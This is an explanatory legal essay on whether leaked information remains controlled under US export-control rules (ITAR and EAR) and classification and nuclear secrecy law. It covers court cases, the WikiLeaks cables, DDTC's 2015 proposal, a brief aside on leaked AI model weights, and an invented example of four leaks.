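# Whether leaked information stays under export control and secrecy law

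## What controlled information is and what a leak could change

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send to other countries or give to foreign nationals, mainly for national security and foreign policy reasons. They cover weapons and machine tools, as well as information such as drawings, manufacturing instructions and software. A leak, or unauthorized disclosure, makes controlled information public without the permission of whoever had authority to release it, whether through theft, a breach of terms or a mistake. Under US law, what happens to the controls after a leak depends on which body of law covers the information. The government and the courts have disagreed about what happens under the arms-export rules.

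### Export control and classification

Congress gave the President power over exports of military equipment in 1940 and extended that power to civilian goods and "technical data" two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2021). A comprehensive peacetime system followed in 1949. Today two departments do most of the licensing. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and information about them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military applications) and some military items. The Treasury administers sanctions, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory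 Commission have their own rules for nuclear exports, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments handle criminal enforcement.

The ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* defines this chiefly as information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item, in forms such as blueprints, photographs and instructions. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles taught in schools and universities. The EAR use "technology" for much the same kind of information about dual-use items.

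Information can be exported without leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the current rules on what the regulations cover, defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the bureau treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Ohio may therefore need a license to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague there.

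The same text separates jurisdiction from licensing. BIS has authority over any item "subject to the EAR", but the exporter needs a license only where a further provision requires one, typically because of what the item is, where it is going or who will use it. If a leak takes information outside the EAR, nearly all of those further provisions stop applying. If the information stays subject to the EAR, a person who wants to send it abroad still has to check them, and may find that no license is necessary.

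Classification is a separate system. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorized official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious that damage would be.

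Export control requires no such decision and covers a private company's own drawing as soon as the drawing fits a definition in the regulations, even if no official has ever seen it. The two systems also exclude different people. Most Americans may not see a classified document, but two US citizens in the United States can ordinarily exchange an export-controlled drawing without asking permission. The export restrictions apply when a foreign person or a foreign destination is involved.

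Export control and secrecy law partly overlap. Classified information about military items counts as technical data under the ITAR, and the EAR's exclusion for published material covers only unclassified technology and software, so nobody can use the export rules to declassify a document. A further category, Restricted Data, covers nuclear-weapon and related information. A statute makes this information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so the statute can bind a private inventor in a way that ordinary classification cannot.

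### Why export controls leave public information alone

Both sets of export rules exclude information that is already public, which the ITAR calls "public domain" and the EAR calls "published". Neither term requires copyright to have expired. A program can be under copyright and still be in the public domain for export purposes, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains. The exclusion is also not unique to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) describes the wording of its rewritten definition as substantially the same as that of four international export-control groups to which the United States belongs.

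A licensing officer decides whether a particular foreign recipient should get a piece of information. The practical case for the exclusion is that if the recipient can read the information in a library, a refusal withholds nothing and burdens only the applicant. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about technology in general, that controls may be ineffective where foreign sources can supply the same thing and may also put US firms at a disadvantage.

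A rule that makes people get a license before they communicate also raises a constitutional problem, because it is a prior restraint, which US courts presume invalid under the First Amendment. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) advised the State Department on how far a draft of the ITAR could go. It found little constitutional difficulty in requiring a license from a company that had agreed to help a foreign firm acquire military technology. Its example was the Edler case of 1978, in which an American aerospace company had sent technical help to a French firm after the government refused it a license. The appeals court read the rules narrowly and ordered a new trial, but accepted that the government could control that kind of assistance.

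The lawyers thought, however, that a licensing requirement would be presumptively unconstitutional for people with no connection to a foreign enterprise, such as a university lecturer or an engineer discussing work with foreign friends at home. This held even if the speaker had reason to believe that a listener might take the information abroad and use it to make arms. Special circumstances, such as a grave and immediate threat to national security, might still justify the requirement.

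This was legal advice rather than a court judgment, and it supports the exclusion only indirectly, because the draft already exempted data that were published or generally available. But if the government ordinarily cannot make a lecturer seek a license for unclassified material that has never been published, it has an even weaker case against someone who repeats what is already in libraries.

*National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a US presidential directive, made it policy that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security required control, agencies were to use classification. The directive relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found a significant transfer of US technology to the Soviet Union but judged that universities and open scientific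 communication contributed little to it.

These arguments do not apply equally well to leaks. The policy on research concerns scientists who choose to publish, so it does not support lifting controls on a design stolen from a manufacturer. The constitutional argument is strongest for people who repeat what they found in public, and much weaker for the thief. The practical argument holds however the information got out, but only to the extent that it spread. A file that sat on an obscure website for an hour is much less available than a library book, and refusing a license might still keep it from someone.

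### Three questions about any leak

People arguing about leaked information often use the answer to one question to settle another. They may infer that anyone can lawfully use a file because it is easy to get on the internet, or that the file is still secret because the person who put it there was a thief. Neither conclusion follows without a rule that connects lawful use to ease of access, or the file's status to the thief's guilt.

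A leak involves three parties: the originator, who held the information under control; the discloser, who made it public; and the recipient, who later obtains or repeats it. It raises separate questions about whether the information is still controlled, whether the discloser broke the law, and what recipients may do.

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed that technical data made public without authorization would remain subject to the ITAR, though the department never adopted this part of the proposal. Anyone who released the data without government approval would have committed a violation. A recipient who passed the data on would have committed one only if he or she knew that the original release was unauthorized. The department added that the government could put a person on notice, after which further sharing would be a violation.

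During the Commerce Department's 2016 rulemaking, a commenter pointed out that the definition of "published" did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and replied that other laws and regulations address such cases. On this view, information can stop being subject to the EAR even though the person who posted it may be prosecuted for theft or sued by the owner.

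The same rule can also leave recipients with different duties. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, a compliance guide for researchers, warns that public availability for export purposes does not remove duties under contracts, confidentiality agreements or sanctions. A stranger who downloads a leaked file may have no export duty, while an employee of the originator who signed a confidentiality agreement may still have to keep the file's contents confidential.

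The Constitution also treats licensing and punishment differently. In a companion opinion on the Commerce rules, *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), the same Justice Department office advised that rules that punish conduct after the fact could cover "a far broader range of conduct" than a licensing scheme. So even if no one needs a license to repeat a leaked file, it remains an open question whether some people could face penalties for doing so.

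### One file, four leaks

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A US company holds an engineering file that it may not send abroad without a license. A government agency has a copy, which the company supplied with a license application. The file is military when the example is about the ITAR and dual-use when it is about the EAR. When the example is about classification law, the company also made the file for the government, and an official classified it. The file then becomes public in one of four ways.

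| Case | Discloser | Where the public finds the file | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's upload | An outsider who broke into the company's systems | A file-sharing network | Permission from anyone |
| The employee's article | An insider acting against the company's terms | A journal held by public libraries | Permission from the company or the government |
| The company's mistake | The originator | The company's open website | A decision to publish, and any government approval |
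| The agency's mistake | A government official | The agency's open website | A decision by someone with authority to release the file |

In each case, the file is assumed to stay up long enough for readers in any country to obtain it. The exposure is therefore roughly the same, so a rule that gives different verdicts must depend on something else, such as the discloser's authority or the kind of outlet. The employee's article is a hard case for the ITAR in particular, because information can enter the public domain through libraries, but nobody with authority agreed to the publication. The agency's mistake is hard for any rule that depends on government approval, because the file came from the government but no one there decided to release it.

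Model weights raise the same problem for artificial intelligence. They are the numbers, learned in training, that make an AI model work, and they can be stored and copied like any other computer file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, including removing its safeguards, without contacting the developer. The developer cannot shut down the copies or reliably count them. A court may order one website to take the file down, but everyone who has already downloaded it keeps a working model, as happened after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023.

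US law contains four positions on whether leaked information stays under control. Under classification law, leaked information stays classified until an official declassifies it or its classification term runs out. The State Department has taken the position that technical data enter the public domain only through an authorized release. Courts that have interpreted the ITAR looked at the channel through which the information was published, and a federal judge found in a 2019 ruling, reported by Courthouse News, that the text does not require the government to approve publication first. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the answer depends on whether the public can get the information without restrictions on passing it on.

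## The view that a leak changes nothing: classified and nuclear information

Classification law has the strictest rule. A leaked document stays classified even if anyone online can read it, and the people who had to protect it before the leak still have to protect it. Officials who defend this rule say that the decision to release a secret belongs to the government, and that if a leak could end classification, anyone able to copy a file could declassify it. They also argue that confirming a leaked document is genuine does further harm.

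### Declassification as an official decision

Under the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526, a leak does not "automatically" declassify information that is the same as what got out, or close to it. An agency's file therefore stays classified even if a newspaper publishes a matching document. The order also defines declassification as an "authorized change" in status, which excludes leaks. President George W. Bush's 2003 order had the same rule.

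The word "automatically" leaves officials free to declassify information in response to a leak. They must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification, which include expected damage to national security, so an official who thinks a leak has already done all the damage it can do may declassify the leaked information. People with authorized access may also challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

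This route can be slow. In 2022, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President, appealed to the panel for a summary of intelligence briefings from the three years before the September 11 attacks. The board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) announced the summary's release.

Executive Order 13526 still appeared to be in force in September 2026. A week after the release, Lauren Harper linked to it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* as the source of nearly all classification rules, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. She complained that agencies classify far too much. In 2017, the last year with figures, agencies reported 49 million decisions to mark new documents because the documents repeated information that was already classified.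 If she is right, the rule on leaks also keeps many documents classified that never needed protection.

Under the order, how far information has spread does matter when the government released it deliberately. An agency that wants to reclassify such information must show, among other things, that it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. This test does not apply after a leak, because the information never lost its classification.

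The order's penalties, which include suspension and loss of access to classified information, cover government staff, contractors, licensees and grantees. They don't cover a member of the public who finds a classified document online, although criminal statutes may still apply.

### Nuclear information

Restricted Data has a different legal basis, which the Energy Department's rulemaking in the Federal Register (2018) traces to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because the statute applies as soon as the information exists.

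The department's rules are less sweeping in practice. Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally decide in writing whether information that a private person produced without a government contract is classified as Restricted Data. The earlier 2014 version also required the department to publish a notice when it classified private work this way.

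Under the Code of Federal Regulations, before classifying new information, the department's classification director considers whether it is so widely known that secrecy "would cast doubt on the credibility of classification programs". The director also weighs whether publication would help other countries or terrorists obtain nuclear weapons, and whether it would benefit public discussion or economic growth. If significant doubt remains, the director must not classify the information. A separate provision bars the director from classifying new information in a previously declassified field if that information is already widespread in the open literature.

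Publication matters much less when the information is classified. A leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, but a senior official will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible".

People with access to Restricted Data who see what looks like Restricted Data in a publication, such as a magazine, may not confirm or expand on its classification or technical accuracy. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a comment can do more damage than the publication by confirming where the information is, that it is classified or that it is correct. The ban has to cover false reports as well as true ones. If weapons scientists corrected every error and stayed silent about everything else, readers would soon learn to treat silence as confirmation.

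A credible leak is a reason to consider declassification, but the policy bars the people best able to judge its credibility from discussing it in public.

### The official acknowledgment test

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but the agency may withhold properly classified ones. Requesters often argue that the information is already public. Courts accept this argument only when the government itself has made the information public, under a doctrine called official acknowledgment.

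The federal appeals court in Washington set out the test in the D.C. Circuit's *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990). Alan Fitzgibbon was a historian studying Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictatorship who disappeared in New York in 1956. Among the material he wanted was the location of a CIA station, which a congressional committee had revealed in 1975. The court required three things:

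1. The requested information must be as specific as the information already released.
2. It must match the information already released.
3. It must already have become public through an official and documented disclosure.

Fitzgibbon lost because his documents concerned 1956, while the congressional report confirmed a CIA presence in the Dominican Republic in 1960 and 1961. The trial judge had thought that confirming a presence a few years earlier would cause no further embarrassment. The D.C. Circuit answered that the agency's activities in a country can change over time, and that the agency's director, rather than a judge, should assess the possible harm.

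A ruling thirty years later shows how close the match must be. The Justice Department's *Osen LLC v. U.S. Cent. Command* (2020) summarizes a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, about photographs of armored vehicles damaged in attacks on American troops in Iraq. The military had released some photographs and withheld about 500 pages of others. The judges found the two sets equally specific, since both showed where a weapon had pierced a vehicle. But they let the military withhold the rest because pictures of one attack did not match pictures of another. The court also accepted the military's argument that a large collection could reveal much more about weaknesses in the armor than a few images.

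The source of the disclosure also matters. In *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that the CIA did not have to acknowledge its relationship with a man even though the government's personnel office had done so.

Valerie Plame Wilson's memoir raised the question of whether information stays classified after the CIA itself discloses it by mistake. A newspaper columnist revealed in 2003 that Wilson worked for the CIA, and the agency later acknowledged her service, but only from January 2002 onward. In 2006 its retirement office sent her a letter giving her dates of service. The letter was on CIA letterhead, came by ordinary mail and had no classification markings. She passed it to a congressman, who placed it in the Congressional Record. The CIA still refused to let her publish the dates of her service before 2002.

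In *Wilson v. CIA* (2009), the Second Circuit sided with the agency. It reasoned that the CIA had not disclosed Wilson's dates of service by sending them to her, since she already knew them and had promised to keep them secret, and that a private letter was not a public record that anyone could easily find. The CIA admitted that it had been careless, but Wilson had chosen to release the letter. The court concluded that a former officer could not use her own unauthorized disclosure to defeat the classification.

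Wilson's lawyer had argued that the CIA's restriction was "nonsensical", Courthouse News reported, because almost anyone except her could write about the publicly known parts of her life. By her account, members of the CIA's review staff had used the words "absurd" and "ludicrous". Judge Robert Katzmann agreed that the law bound her, but he thought the agency's position made little sense, according to the First Amendment Coalition. The majority relied partly on a classified statement that the judges read in private, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the CIA's reasons were.

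A successful claim of official acknowledgment stops an agency from withholding particular information, or from censoring a former employee who wants to publish it, but it does not declassify the information. The Justice Department's *ACLU v. DOD* (2020), a letter to a trial judge, describes a case in which The New York Times argued that President Trump's public remarks had revealed a CIA program to arm Syrian rebels. The Second Circuit found the remarks too ambiguous to count as acknowledgment. It also declined to rule that officials could declassify a program inadvertently by talking about it, because declassification requires designated officials to follow set procedures.

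### Why confirmation can do harm

After a leak, a foreign intelligence service may hold a mixture of genuine documents, errors and forgeries. It can use official confirmation to work out which parts to believe. In another case about CIA records, the D.C. Circuit (1990) quoted its earlier view that even when the press has widely discussed a fact, acknowledgment from an authoritative source "might well be new information". In Wilson's case, the Second Circuit reasoned that foreign governments can often ignore an embarrassing press report about the CIA but may feel compelled to retaliate after an official statement.

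The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had held him in Poland, and journalists had widely reported this. The US government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

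Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion held that the privilege could cover information that was already public. The CIA depends on foreign services that expect it to keep their cooperation secret, and confirming a partner's role could damage that trust even if everyone already believed the story. The contractors had worked so closely with the agency that their testimony would amount to confirmation by the CIA. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. He argued that judges should not pretend to be ignorant of what they know as citizens, and suspected that the government wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

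These arguments are reasons for officials and former insiders to stay silent. They are much weaker reasons to restrain a stranger, whose repetition of a leaked document confirms nothing. They are also weaker for engineering files than for intelligence operations, because a competent engineer can often test a leaked design by calculation or experiment without official confirmation. An official hint about which of several designs is genuine could still save time, however. The courts have mostly deferred to the agencies' predictions of harm, so their rulings are not independent evidence that confirmation causes that harm.

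### Federal staff after the WikiLeaks releases

The rule had its largest test in late 2010, when WikiLeaks and several newspapers began to publish about 250,000 State Department cables. The White House Office of Management and Budget told federal employees and contractors that the classified documents remained classified wherever they appeared. It told them not to open the documents on unclassified government computers, and to contact a security office if they had downloaded one by accident. They could still read news reports about the cables. The office said it was concerned that staff would copy classified material onto systems not secure enough to hold it.

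The Library of Congress blocked the WikiLeaks site on its computers, including those used by the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts brief Congress on foreign policy. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, reported that some analysts thought the block would harm their work. Foreign governments and journalists could study the cables freely, while many of the Americans whose jobs called for reading them could not. Lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners had a similar problem in 2011, after newspapers published leaked files about their clients. The Justice Department first told them the files were still classified, then let them read the files on their own computers but not save or print them.

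The government had fair reasons to keep the documents off unsecured networks and to stop officials from confirming that they were genuine. It could have done both and still let analysts read them, since agencies could have supplied copies on secure systems to staff who needed them.

The cables also showed how the acknowledgment test works after a mass leak. The American Civil Liberties Union requested 23 of them under the Freedom of Information Act. The State Department released 11 with passages removed and withheld the other 12. A federal judge upheld its decision in 2012 because no official had acknowledged the leaked versions as authentic. The department's attempt to avoid confirming the leak gave readers new information, because anyone could compare the 11 redacted cables with the copies online and see which passages the department considered sensitive.

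### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 the government tried to apply the nuclear secrecy rules to people who had never promised to keep a secret. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no security clearance and said he had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. When the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the article's accuracy, officials replied that it contained Restricted Data. The government sued to stop publication.

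Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that much of the information was available elsewhere, but found that the article contained important concepts that did not appear to be public. He reasoned that wrongly granting the injunction would seriously infringe press freedom, but wrongly refusing it might contribute to nuclear war.

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with similar material on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials removed the report and said they had declassified it by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in June. His decision fits the view that neither mistaken declassification nor physical access ends secrecy.

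In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was lawful.

The government had conceded only that an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret, not that the information had stopped being Restricted Data. Its lawsuit to suppress the article had also undermined the policy of not commenting, because it showed readers that officials believed the article contained a real nuclear secret. The case therefore supports the strict view of legal status, but it also shows that this status can do little once several people have the information and none of them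 has a duty to the government to keep it secret.

### Public sources in espionage trials

Defendants in espionage cases have sometimes had more success arguing that the information was public. The main espionage statute covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified, so courts have had to decide when public material counts.

In *United States v. Heine* (1945), the Second Circuit reversed Edmund Heine's espionage conviction for reports on the American aircraft industry, which he had compiled for a German company from newspapers, magazines, technical catalogs and conversations. Judge Learned Hand observed that anyone willing to find and collate this material could lawfully have done so. The armed services had not tried to keep it secret, and Hand thought it was up to them to decide what was safe to publish. The court upheld Heine's separate conviction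 for failing to register as a foreign agent.

*United States v. Squillacote* (2000) narrowed the defense. Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer, had given classified documents to an undercover FBI agent posing as a South African official. She and her husband argued that much of the content was publicly available. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld their convictions. It held that the government's own assessments have special value because they show what the government believes. A closely guarded document could therefore still relate to the national defense even if outsiders had published or guessed the same facts.

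The decisions are fairly easy to reconcile despite their different outcomes, because Heine used information that the government had never tried to protect, while Squillacote handed over documents that it was still protecting. Neither decision lets a thief create a defense by publishing a secret first. They also don't settle how far the First Amendment protects a publisher, which is a separate question from whether the information is still secret.

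### The four leaks under classification law

In the invented example, the company made its file for the government and an official classified it. The file stays classified after the thief uploads it, however many people download it. The employee's article does not change the classification either, even after libraries have shelved the journal. The employee may also have signed a secrecy agreement like Wilson's, and would still be bound by it after publishing the article. The company's mistake does not declassify the file, because a contractor has no power to do that. The order allows sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate disclosure.

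The file also stays classified after the agency's mistake, because nobody with authority decided to change its status. Under the order, a missing classification marking would not change it either. The company must keep protecting its own copy until an authorized official declassifies the information. The company cannot rely on the Commerce Department's exclusion for published material, which covers only unclassified information.

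But the agency's mistake might affect what it can withhold. Wilson lost partly because the CIA's letter to her was private. Anyone can easily find a file on an agency's open website, and a requester could argue that posting it was an official and documented disclosure. The agency would answer that the employee who posted it had no authority to speak for it. *Wilson* does not settle that dispute. If the requester won, the agency would have to release the same information on request. It could still withhold related files that did not match, and other agencies would not necessarily have to release their copies.

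## The State Department's view that only authorized release counts

The executive order on classification has an explicit rule about leaks, but the ITAR do not. DDTC interprets the ITAR to mean that technical data enter the public domain only if a government body with the necessary authority has approved their release. The State Department never adopted the 2015 proposal to write this view into the regulations, but DDTC maintained that the requirement already existed.

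### The eight channels

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), information is in the public domain if it is published and "generally accessible or available to the public" through one of eight channels:

1. sales at newsstands and bookstores
2. subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information
3. second-class mailing privileges granted by the US government
4. libraries that are open to the public or that supply documents to it
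5. patents available at any patent office
6. unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event in the United States that is generally accessible to the public
7. public release in any form, after approval by the responsible government department or agency
8. fundamental research at US universities, where scientists ordinarily publish and share the results

Only the seventh channel refers to government approval of the release, so the others presumably do not require it. Otherwise the phrase would add nothing. The seventh channel also covers information that nobody has published in the usual sense, so approval seems to take the place of distribution through a bookstore or library.

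This definition matters because it works as an exclusion rather than an exemption. Clif Burns, who had advised the defense in an ITAR prosecution, explained the difference in Export Law Blog's *Here We Go Again* (2008). An exemption lets someone export technical data without a license under certain conditions, and it generally does not cover exports to China and other proscribed countries. Information in the public domain is not technical data at all, so the ITAR do not restrict sending it anywhere, including China. If a leak puts a file into the public domain, it therefore removes every ITAR restriction on that file.

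According to Export Law Blog, DDTC held before 2015 that pictures online were not in the public domain because the list does not mention the internet. On that reading, a file leaked to a website could stay under control even without a requirement that releases be authorized.

In September 2022, the State Department moved the definition from § 120.11 of the regulations to § 120.34. The department wrote in the rule that made the move, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), that no one's substantive rights or obligations would change, so arguments about the old section apply equally to the new one.

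### Prior approval and its repeal

The ITAR once had an explicit approval rule. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2017), a request for a Supreme Court hearing by the law firm Stagg, P.C., which opposes DDTC's view, gives the fullest history of the rule. A note in the old regulations made anyone who wanted to publish technical data responsible for getting government approval first, even if a company or an individual had developed the data without a government contract.

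The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 1978 that the approval requirement was unconstitutional because it put no limits on officials' discretion to refuse and gave speakers no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. The office gave similar advice in 1981. In July 1984 it reviewed another draft in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984). That December the State Department issued new regulations, effective January 1, 1985. According to the petition, they dropped the approval requirement and added the public-domain exclusion.

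People who worked with the rules disagreed about what the repeal had achieved. In comments under the 2008 blog post, John Black wrote that companies had needed no approval since December 1984, and that a company that published data in breach of a government contract would violate the contract but not the ITAR. Another reader, signing as Mr. L, thought the definition existed mainly for people who come across information and need to know whether they can pass it on. On this reading, recipients can rely on the channel where they found the information, even though the originator still needs permission to publish it. DDTC later rejected this intermediate position, under which only the discloser would be punished.

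The government had also argued in court against the position it later took. In the mid-1990s, when the ITAR still covered encryption, a developer named Bernstein sued the State Department over its controls. He had asked an official, Charles Ray, about putting technical data in a public library without approval, and Ray had told him that this could be an export violation. Bernstein argued that this made the exclusion for published information circular, because information stayed under control until someone published it and nobody could publish it without approval. In a 1996 brief, which Export Law Blog quoted after the 2015 proposal, the government's lawyers called this reading "by far the most un-reasonable interpretation of the provision".

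### The 2015 proposal

One part of the June 2015 proposal would have widened the definition of the public domain, and the other would have narrowed it. The first would have replaced the list of channels with a general test, because the State Department considered the list too rigid for new media. Unclassified information would be in the public domain once it was available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The examples included public websites and even manuscripts that an author had sent to a journal's editors.

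The second part added a condition. Technical data would not be in the public domain if someone had made them available without authorization from one of four sources:

- DDTC
- the Defense Department's Office of Security Review
- the government contracting body with authority to allow the release
- another US government official with that authority

The authorization requirement applied whether or not the government had paid for the work. A company that designed a military component with its own money could not put the drawings into the public domain simply by publishing them. The department said that people would not need authorization for the results of fundamental research, general principles taught in schools or information in patents.

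Under the proposal, a person who posted technical data on the internet without authorization would commit a violation even without specific knowledge that a foreigner would read the data.

Under the proposal, recipients would be liable only if they knew the original release was unauthorized. The offense would cover foreigners as well as Americans who exported leaked data or made it public again, unless DDTC gave written permission. It would not cover reading or keeping a leaked file. It also would not stop an American from giving the file to another American in the United States, since that would not count as an export.

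The government could also create the required knowledge by notifying someone. Suppose a blogger finds a drawing online on Monday and reposts it without knowing where it came from. On Tuesday, DDTC sends the blogger a letter explaining that nobody authorized the original release. If the blogger posts the drawing again on Wednesday, that is a violation, although the drawing's legal status has not changed. The department reasoned that it could warn people not to spread such data because they were still technical data.

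The department explained the power in a single sentence and gave no procedure for contesting a notice. A notice would bind only the people who received it, so it would work better against one influential website than against thousands of anonymous downloaders. Sending a notice would also confirm to the recipient that the data were genuine, and classification officials try to avoid such confirmation.

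### Why DDTC called the requirement "not new"

The department described the authorization requirement as a more explicit statement of existing law. Exporting technical data requires a license or other approval, and the department treats publishing data in a journal or on a website as an export because it makes them available to foreign readers. Data being published for the first time are not yet in the public domain, so they are still technical data, and publishing them without approval is therefore an unlicensed export.

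This argument is coherent, although it is hard to reconcile with the 1984 repeal and the government's 1996 brief. But it shows only that the discloser broke the law, not that the data stay under control afterward. Under the definition, that depends on whether the information is published and generally accessible. Whether the publisher had permission matters only in the seventh channel. To keep leaked data under control, DDTC has to read "published" as "lawfully published" throughout. The department asserted that result in 2015, but its explanation of why the requirement was not new defended only the duty to seek approval before publishing.

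### The case for requiring authorization

The best argument for DDTC's reading is that people should not be able to end control of information by publishing it without authorization. For example, an engineer might be unable to get a license to send a missile drawing to a foreign company. If publication alone ended control, the engineer could put the drawing in a public library, and the company could copy it freely. The engineer would have broken the law once, but every later transfer would be legal, including the engineer's own. A foreign government that wanted the drawing badly enough could decide that getting it was worth the engineer's punishment.

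The engineer can still be punished for the first release, which answers part of this argument. The ITAR also control "defense services" separately. The current definition, in the State Department's 2022 text, covers helping foreign persons to design, make or repair military items, and it applies whether or not the helper uses public-domain information. So even if the leak ended control of the drawing itself, an American who helped the foreign company build the missile from it would still need a license. That help may be worth more to the company than the drawing when the manufacturing process is difficult.

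Republication can also do harm by bringing leaked data to a much larger audience. A drawing in a single library may have had only a few readers, none of them arms manufacturers, before someone posts it on a popular website. DDTC's reading would let the government stop that by sending a notice. This is a good reason to control leaked data that haven't spread far, but DDTC's rule would also cover a drawing that every foreign arms manufacturer already had.

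The kind of information at stake strengthens both arguments. During the export-control reforms of the 2010s, the government aimed to keep under the ITAR only the items that give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. The State Department (2016) described this as "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items". If the list is that selective, a leak from it is likely to matter more than a leak of ordinary industrial know-how.

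### What a reader cannot know

The main practical objection is that readers usually cannot tell whether anyone authorized a document's release. Classified documents normally carry markings that give the reader some warning, but an unclassified engineering drawing may have none. Export Law Blog gave the example of a picture of a fighter jet on the internet. Someone who wants to repost it cannot find out whether an official approved its release, and probably cannot even identify the officials in the last two of the four categories.

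The proposal had no time limit either, so the same uncertainty applied to old material. Stagg, P.C. complained that information in public libraries since the 1950s would still be controlled if its first publisher had not obtained approval. Defense companies would have had to check everything they had ever posted about their own products.

DDTC's answer was the knowledge requirement, which would protect an ordinary reader who did not know where a document came from. That protection would depend on what "knowledge" meant, and the blog expressed doubt that it would stay limited to actual knowledge. In another part of the ITAR, on whether an item was specially designed for military use, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If the same meaning applied to leaks, a reader who had suspicions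 and chose not to investigate could be at risk.

The requirement would also burden the best-informed people most. Stagg, P.C. wanted to use published technical information as examples in talks about export law. The firm told the Supreme Court that it could not do so safely because it knew the government had never authorized the original publication. A less expert speaker who did not know this could have presented the same information without committing the proposed offense.

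Asking for permission can be burdensome. DDTC considers a license request from an American only if the applicant has registered with it, which cost at least $2,250 a year in 2017, according to the petition. The guideline for a decision was sixty days, with open-ended exceptions. Under the regulations, officials may refuse a license whenever they consider refusal "otherwise advisable". DDTC might answer that the Defense Department's security review is easier, an argument Mr. L expected from the government in 2008. But a review that suits a defense contractor may suit a librarian or a journalist much less well.

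### What became of the proposal

In June 2016 the State Department adopted some of the proposed definitions, including those of "export" and "release". It postponed the rest, including "public domain", and said it would answer the public comments on them in separate rulemakings. It also postponed the clause that would have listed posting on the internet as an export, and said existing controls would stay in place in the meantime.

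The separate rulemaking on public domain has not produced a new definition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2020) still had the old list of channels. The State Department completed its renumbering in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2023) but declined to consider substantive changes to existing text. Stagg's *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (2025) lists ten rules on DDTC's agenda for the year from September 2025, none of which concerned the public domain. The definition had the same wording in February 2026. In August, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended a temporary change to the list of controlled military electronics but did not amend the definition.

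The authorization requirement may still apply even though the proposal was not adopted. DDTC had presented the requirement as existing law, and government lawyers confirmed in later litigation that they read the existing rules this way. The proposal would also have protected recipients who did not know that a release was unauthorized, but the department never adopted that provision. According to the petition, criminal penalties apply only to knowing violations, but civil penalties of more than $500,000 can apply without proof of fault. If DDTC's reading of the existing rules is correct, a person who innocently exports leaked data may have less protection now than under the proposal.

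### The four leaks under the State Department's view

In the invented example, the file now contains unclassified military data, and no government body with authority approved its release. DDTC would say the file remains technical data in all four cases. The knowledge rule in the 2015 proposal would still have given the people involved different duties.

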